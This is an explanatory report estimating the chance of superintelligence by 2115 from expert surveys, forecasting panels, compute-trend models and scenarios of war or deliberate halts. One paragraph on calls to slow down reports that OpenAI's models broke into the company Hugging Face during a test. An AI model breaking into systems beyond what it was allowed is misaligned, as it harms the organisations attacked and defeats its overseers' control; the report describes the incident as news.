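Mathematics also gives a reason to doubt that intelligence must stop at the human level. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a computer could simulate and treats simpler ones as more likely. It updates these probabilities as it observes the world, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No other agent earns more reward on average across those environments when simpler ones are weighted more heavily.

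No real computer can run AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues explain that programs can approximate it more closely with more compute. The simplest approximations need so much compute for each small improvement that they are useless in practice. AIXI therefore supports the last step of the argument only in theory. Turning more compute into superintelligence in practice would take far more efficient methods, which researchers may or may not find by 2115.

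## What do forecasts say about 2115?

Hardly anyone has published a forecast of superintelligence for 2115. Most forecasts are about human-level AI, and most of the recent ones give it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100. To estimate the chance of superintelligence by 2115, we also have to estimate how long it would take to get there from human-level AI. The result ranges from about 16% to about 80%, depending mainly on which forecast of human-level AI we start from. Some of these forecasts assume that nothing seriously disrupts science in the meantime.

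### Asking about superintelligence directly

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire about superintelligence to four groups of experts, including people at two conferences and the most-cited authors in AI. About 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The median respondent also gave a 75% chance that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level.

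Multiplying 90% by 75% gives about a 68% chance of superintelligence by 2105, and the figure for 2115 would be a little higher. This estimate is rough, because the people who expected human-level AI early may not be the ones who expected the next step to be quick. It also depends on the choice of experts, since the most-cited authors gave the next step only a 50% chance.

Cybernews, a trade publication, asked 103 researchers a similar question in October 2026. It defined superintelligence as a system considerably better than the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% in more than 25 years. That last answer could mean 2055 or 2155, so it doesn't show how many expected superintelligence by 2115. Another 5.9% thought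 superintelligence already exists, so some respondents must have used a much lower standard than Bostrom's. The poll is more useful for judging whether AGI is possible. About half the researchers thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, but only 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it.

### Every task or every occupation?

The largest surveys are by AI Impacts, which questions researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 of them gave in October 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply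 than human workers, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

The two dates are 69 years apart, and a gap has appeared in every survey, even though the two events should be nearly the same. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do the surgeon's job too.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
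|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the newest AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts collected 1,580 usable responses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The forecast for occupations now reaches 50% before 2115, which the previous forecast narrowly failed to do.

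Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. One possible cause is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". If respondents to the question about occupations were worried about wars or bans, they would have given later dates. But this probably can't explain most of the gap. The 2023 forecast for tasks gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which implies roughly 30% by 2037, when the forecast for occupations was at 10%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have had to expect about a two-thirds chance of a major disruption within 14 years.

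The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That probably made them think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests another explanation, that full automation requires businesses to use the machines. Some respondents may have understood the term that way, but the instructions for both questions were to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

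Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. Half the participants received fixed years and gave a probability for each, while the other half received fixed probabilities and gave the years. The 50% date for every task was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities.

Most of the researchers surveyed probably don't have a settled view of when machines will outperform people, since their answers change by decades with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues also point out that expertise in AI isn't expertise in forecasting. The recent shift towards earlier dates is more informative than any single date, because AI Impacts asked very similar questions each time. But the shift is partly a change of mood. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, while the dates for 32 specific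 tasks moved only one year closer on average.

The answers are weakest for distant years like 2115. Participants who were asked about fixed years were usually given dates 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so in 2023 the furthest was 2073. To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Those participants' curves are therefore extrapolations after 2073. A gamma curve also always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that there is a real chance the forecast event will never happen. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves both involve judgement calls.

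The response rate was also low, at about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts recruits. The answers predate all AI developments in 2025 and 2026.

### What the forecasting panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, collects forecasts from experts and from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The question about AGI was whether Bostrom would publicly affirm that it exists, and the tournament did not define the term. The median superforecaster gave this about a 21% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. Participants made these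 forecasts shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel answered a more precise question about AGI, which *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' forecasts therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, half of the 80%.

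The 80% is a forecast of what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite a forecast of AGI. Someone might be sure that AGI will exist by 2100 but doubt that most colleagues will admit it, in which case 80% would be too low. Or the panel might accept a system that falls short of the definition. A reader's update to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, describes a correction to an earlier result with the same problem. The institute had presented that result as an ordinary probability, but each expert had predicted what share of the panel would choose a given answer.

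The forecast for 2050 roughly doubled between the tournament and the 2026 panel, but the forecast for 2100 rose only five percentage points. The questions and participants differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that rapid progress has mostly led people to expect AGI sooner and has done less to persuade those who doubt it will arrive this century.

Other forecasters expect it much sooner. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends have central estimates in the 2030s, according to the 2026 review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The update's title gives 2027 as the year of the intelligence explosion.

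### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the most influential model based on computing trends. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when someone could afford it. For the amount of computation, she drew on several "biological anchors", which are guesses based on living things. One was the amount of computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Others started from the human brain and differed in the length of the tasks the AI would have to learn. Cotra compared a weighted average of the anchors with the expected growth in effective compute, which gave a central date in the early 2050s.

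Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that Cotra's forecast was about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated software progress. She expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year in later data from Epoch AI. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but in the later data their efficiency tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, that underestimate accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the two growth rates for effective compute.

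Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the efficiency of image classifiers doubled every 16 months. She then mistakenly assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly test and improve training efficiency for a system nobody has trained yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other main part. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which let AI speed up its own development, gave a date of 2043. With Epoch AI's growth rates, it gives 2030.

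This is good evidence that software progress can surprise forecasters, but it doesn't show that 2030 is right. AGI doesn't exist yet, so Alexander can only compare the corrected date with what other forecasters now believe. The tripling is also uncertain, for the same reasons as every estimate of algorithmic progress.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thought the method itself was wrong. He saw no reason to believe that the anchors had anything to do with how much computation AGI needs, and he expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Others have since added that averaging several guesses helps only if each one is sensible, so giving a small weight to an anchor that has no connection to the answer doesn't fix the problem. They also argue that the reasoning models of 2024, which improve their answers by using more computation on each question, were the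 kind of change that the forecasting model couldn't predict.

Alexander replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. The date barely moves if we keep only the most plausible one, a human brain learning tasks that take hours to days. He also considers the change in 2024 too small to matter when the gap was about twelve orders of magnitude. I think Yudkowsky's criticism is stronger as an objection to any exact date than as a reason to expect AGI later, because he expected AGI sooner than Cotra did.

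A blogger known as Nostalgebraist objected that the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since enough hardware makes almost any amount of computation affordable. Alexander answers that AGI now seems likely to arrive before hardware progress stops. If it doesn't, its arrival date depends on how fast software improves. If hardware and spending had stopped growing in 2020, software progress alone would close a gap of twelve factors of ten in about 25 years if efficiency tripled every year. At 30% a year, it would take about 105 years, which is too late for 2115.

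### Forecasting from the record of past effort

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), Davidson had earlier tried to forecast AGI without looking at what AI can do. Davidson imagines somebody who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year this person learns how many researchers the field had, how much computation it used, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson then asks what chance this person should give to AGI being built.

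The simplest version treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Each failure is a reason to think that the chance is lower. After n failures, the estimated chance of success in the next year is

1 ÷ (n + m)

where m depends on how hard the problem seemed at the start. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule sets m at 2. That would have meant an even chance of AGI in the first year of trying, which Davidson considers absurd. He instead chooses starting assumptions by comparing AGI with other things, hence the name "semi-informative".

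Science often achieves ambitious goals within a few decades, so Davidson thinks AGI deserved at least a 5% chance of being developed in the first 50 years of research. But only two developments, farming and the Industrial Revolution, have transformed work and society as much as AGI might, which is a reason to keep the chance low. He also looks at how long mathematicians take to settle famous conjectures, though he gives this comparison the least weight.

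Setting m to 300 reproduces his central estimates from these comparisons, 4% by 2036 and 18% by 2100. If there have been n failures so far and there would be N by the target year, the chance of success in between is

1 − (m + n − 1) ÷ (m + N − 1)

From the end of 2026, n is 70 and N for 2115 is 159, so the chance is 1 − 369 ÷ 458, or about 19%. With Laplace's value of 2 it would be 56%, so the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. After allowing for the rapid growth in AI researchers and computation, Davidson estimates 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100.

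The choice of comparisons is debatable. Davidson's reviewers suggested others, such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply, which would give lower probabilities. The bigger limitation is that the model deliberately leaves out how good AI has become and how fast it is improving, and Davidson doesn't present 20% as his overall view. That figure is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about language models, but we know a great deal about them. His later model, which uses evidence about AI, gives a much earlier date.

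### From AGI to superintelligence

To turn a forecast of AGI into one of superintelligence, we need to estimate how long it might take to get from one to the other. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans in every profession two years and thirty years after machines could do every task. The median answers were 10% and 60%.

Those answers don't imply a sudden takeoff. The same researchers gave about an even chance that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Forecasters in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* were more sceptical about the near future. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that AI will soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and superforecasters gave a median of 8%.

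Suppose, as an example, that the chance of the second step is 60% over thirty years and stays the same for each further year. The chance that it happens within t years of AGI is then

1 − 0.4^(t ÷ 30)

which means about 3% in each year that it hasn't happened yet. For AGI, the next table uses the 2026 panel's figures of about 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, spreads the dates evenly within each period, and assumes another 4% between 2101 and 2115.

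| When AGI arrives | Chance of that | Chance that superintelligence follows by 2115 | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2050 | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| 2051–2100 | 40% | 67% | 27% |
| 2101–2115 | 4% | 19% | 1% |
| Later or never | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 64% |

The result is probably a little too high, because the survey's thirty-year period starts when machines can do every task, including physical ones, while the panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work. The formula also assumes that superintelligence always arrives eventually. A one-in-five chance that AI stays near human level permanently would lower the total from 64% to 51%.

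The choice of AGI forecast matters more. With the same formula, Müller and Bostrom's survey gives about 80%, while Davidson's central estimates give about 16%. The 2024 AI Impacts survey gives very different results for its two questions. The occupations question gives about 40%. The tasks question gives at least 46%, counting only the cases where machines can do every task by 2042. So the unexplained gap between the answers to two nearly identical questions could move the forecast for 2115 from below 50% to above it.

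### War, collapse and delay

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, as AI Impacts did for its question about tasks. To forecast what will actually happen, we have to remove that assumption.

Not every catastrophe would stop AI research. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the study counted a loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, and research could easily continue after that. The 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe much more strictly, as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave such an event a 9% chance by 2100, and the median expert gave it 20%.

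Even such a disaster might not prevent superintelligence by 2115. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, yet governments built some of the first electronic computers during it. A nuclear war could do far more lasting damage, especially to the chip industry, which depends on a few companies in a few countries. But the knowledge would survive in many places, and the survivors might have decades to rebuild.

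We can estimate the effect of a delay by moving every AGI date in the table to a later year. A two-year delay lowers the total by about one percentage point, while a 20-year delay lowers it from 64% to about 49%. Superintelligence by 2115 would become very unlikely only if research stopped for most of the century.

Some disasters also wouldn't count against the claim. If a superintelligence caused human extinction, for example, it would already have existed. IDM mentions that forecasters in the earlier tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%.

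### Could people decide not to build it?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement sets no end date, so the ban might last five years or a hundred.

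Calls to slow down became more common in 2026, after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development in September and that OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff he was open to it. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, which it said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses show that a company can stop when it is worried, but both were meant to make continued development safer, not to prevent superintelligence.

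Researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% were most optimistic about faster progress over the next five years, 34% about slower progress and 29% about the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the Cybernews poll, almost 40% did. The samples and questions differ, so we can't tell how much opinion has changed. Many people who want AI to slow down also wouldn't support stopping it for good.

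A halt would have to last for decades and cover every country that could build a superintelligence. Human cloning is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. But human cloning offers little military or economic advantage, while superintelligence might offer an enormous one. Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them.

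A limit on hardware would probably be the easiest kind of halt to AI development to enforce, since large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But better software steadily reduces the number of chips somebody would need to break the rules. If training a superintelligence would take ten million H100 chips today, and software efficiency grows g-fold a year, the same training run would take ten million ÷ g^t chips after t years.

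| Years after the limit begins | Chips needed if software improves 1.3 times a year | Chips needed if software improves 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 725,000 | 169 |
| 20 | 53,000 | Less than 1 |
| 40 | 277 | Less than 1 |
| 60 | 1 or 2 | Less than 1 |

A limit on computing power that at first affected only a few giant data centres would eventually have to cover small companies, and then perhaps personal computers. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit as software improved, but they wouldn't know exactly how far software had come, because somebody could make a discovery in secret.

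But the limit would also slow software progress if researchers need more and more computation to test their ideas, and a ban on publishing or doing such research would slow it further. If software efficiency could improve by at most another factor of a thousand, the run in the example would always need at least 10,000 chips, which inspectors might have a good chance of finding.

A halt would be easiest to maintain if software progress is weak, but superintelligence would also be least likely without a halt in that case. If software progress is strong, a ban has to control research as well as chips, and for much longer than any government can plan. So we shouldn't treat the success of a halt as independent of the rest of the forecast.

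As a rough example, suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of preventing superintelligence until after 2115, and a deliberate halt has a 15% chance of doing so if no disaster does. The chance of avoiding both is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%. This would lower the 80% from Müller and Bostrom's survey to about 65%, and the 64% from the 2026 panel to about 52%. The panel's members may already have allowed for wars and bans, however, so the second adjustment may count some of the risk twice.
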